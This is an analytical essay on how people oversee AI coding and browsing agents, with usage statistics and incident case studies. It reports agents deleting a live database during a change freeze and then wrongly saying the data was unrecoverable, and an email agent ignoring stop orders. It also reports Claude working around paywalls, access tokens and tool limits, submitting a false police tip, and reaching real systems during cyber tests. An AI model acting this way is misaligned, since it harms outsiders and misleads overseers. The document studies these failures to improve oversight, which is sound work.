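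Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is better evidence because it measures results as well as interruptions. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and both the models and the tasks may have changed in those months. A proper test would randomly assign people to approve each step or to watch, plant the same wrong actions in both groups' sessions, and count how many each group stopped before they caused damage.

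### Longer runs and more agents

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn in Claude Code hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was steady, with no jump at each new model release. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed along with better models. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

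Few people watch a 45-minute run closely, especially when they have several going at once. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found similar growth in the use of OpenAI's Codex. They had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task that individual users requested. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take eight or more hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

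In a week in June 2026, most Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once (67.4% of those with company accounts and 63.9% of those with personal accounts). At OpenAI, only 10.7% of staff kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more together at some point. An employee at the 99th percentile had agents do about 71 hours of work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running day and night. To watch all of that work in a ten-hour day, the employee would have to follow about seven hours of it every hour.

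The first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. People seem to hand over the bulk of a task first and refine it afterwards. If so, a misunderstanding about the goal affects the longest stretch of work, and the best time for the agent to ask is before it starts. Johnston and colleagues give no figures on approvals, so it is unclear from their study whether people who run more agents check each one less.

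Anthropic's staff work in much the same way. In August 2025, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and engineers said they preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check or had low stakes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

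About 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a news report on the study (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For some of that time, agents had probably finished their work and were waiting for a new task rather than an answer to a question. The share of sessions that employees spent on managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%.

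Many of these people can no longer read everything the agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output at 250 words a minute. The last column adds how much of that output four hours of reading would cover.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share covered by four hours of reading |
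|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 33% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 15% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 9% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1% |

Much of this output isn't worth reading, but somebody has to choose the 1% that is. If the agent chooses by writing a summary, it also largely decides which of its mistakes the engineer will see. The engineer still has formal authority over all the output, but in practice can use it only on what the summary mentions.

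The agents were also bad at showing which of their questions mattered. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the engineer is doing at that moment. Some employees have built tools to sort the requests, including an agent that triages questions from other agents. Wang and colleagues note that customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, follow rules for when to involve a person, and that the company can change the thresholds when it is short of staff. That makes sense for questions worth little more than the attention they take. If a refund could not be recovered, though, it is better to make the customer wait for a person than to let the agent issue it without asking.

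It is hard to tell whether this delegation has made the work worse. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. This is somewhat reassuring, but the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and counting deletions and reversals misses mistakes that nobody found.

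### Instructions to wait that didn't hold

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to make any without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway. Lemkin wrote online at the time that the agent then said the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function, and it worked.

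The agent was already required to ask first, so recommending that again would achieve nothing. Narrower limits on what it could do would have prevented the deletion if the software had enforced them, and Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones. Faster reporting wouldn't have helped much, but a more accurate report would have, because nearly all the lost data was recoverable and a principal who believed the agent would have recovered none of it.

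*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the second case. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to a real inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails. Yue ordered it to stop from a phone, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer where it was working.

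The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed the messages to fit the model's working memory. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply is weak evidence that the agent had the instruction in memory while it was deleting emails, because Yue's question repeated it.

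An instruction to ask first works only when the agent follows it. If an agent follows it in 95% of sessions and the team head catches 80% of errors when asked, together they stop 76% of errors instead of 80%. But the failures aren't spread evenly. An agent that loses the instruction stops asking for the rest of the session, and this is more likely to happen in a long session with a lot to delete. Tests on a small inbox won't show this problem, however often the agent passes them.

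Yue's agent needed permission only to read messages and write a list. If the email account had allowed nothing more, the forgotten instruction wouldn't have mattered. A faster report wouldn't have helped, because Yue already knew what was happening and had no way to stop it. People who supervise an agent by watching it depend completely on the stop button, so the button has to work from wherever they are and cut off the agent's access rather than send it another message it may ignore.

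### Restrictions that agents worked around

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was meant to require a payment or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and says it notified each agency.

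In most of these cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Such a restriction is evidence about what the agent is permitted to do, even if its principal never mentioned the matter. For example, the owner of a site that charges for its data has not agreed to give it away. The agent could have asked, and a person would probably have answered correctly, because "May I get this data without paying?" is an easy question. But to ask, the agent had to recognize that the restriction raised a question of permission, and it apparently treated the restriction as a technical problem.

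Asking the principal would not always have been enough, either. A user can't authorise an agent to enter someone else's server, so the agent must not be permitted to take such actions, whatever the principal says.

A report would have helped only if it described how the agent got the result as well as the result itself. An agent that hands over the requested data without mentioning the restriction appears to have done a good job, so the reader has no reason to open the log and may well give the agent the same task again. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

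An earlier case had more serious effects on outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had routinely allowed internet access in such tests but no longer does. Removing access protects outsiders even if the model doesn't recognise where the exercise ends, and an exercise on a simulated network has little need for it.

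These cases came from tests and internal use, some with safeguards switched off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often customers' agents do anything similar. But they show that an agent's mistakes can affect people who never agreed to use one and who don't receive its questions or reports.

### Mistakes that took months to find

One of the forms that Claude submitted was a tip about an unsolved murder. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model's submission, "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia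 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

An automatic process that invents its own tasks probably has nobody available to answer questions. If the model had asked, the run would have stopped, and that would have been fine because nobody needed the form. A rule against submitting forms on real sites would have had the same effect without relying on the model to ask. The model could have practiced just as well on copies of the pages.

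A faster report would have mattered more here than in Yue's case. The tip seems to have done little harm because it ended up marked as spam, but a detective who took it seriously could have spent weeks on it. Only the police could put that right, and only once somebody told them. When an action affects an outsider, a report that reaches the principal in time may still reach the outsider too late. A delay also gives the agent time to repeat its mistake, which at once a week would be about a dozen times in 81 days.

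Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an even longer delay. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only after staff came across them in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

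A rule to ask before touching real systems might not have prevented this, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation sees no reason to ask. Actually closing the connection would have prevented it. The logs recorded what happened, but for months nobody checked the right ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years, so a principal with this many agents can't check the logs without another model. That model can start reviewing while the agents are still running, early enough to warn the owner of any system they have entered.
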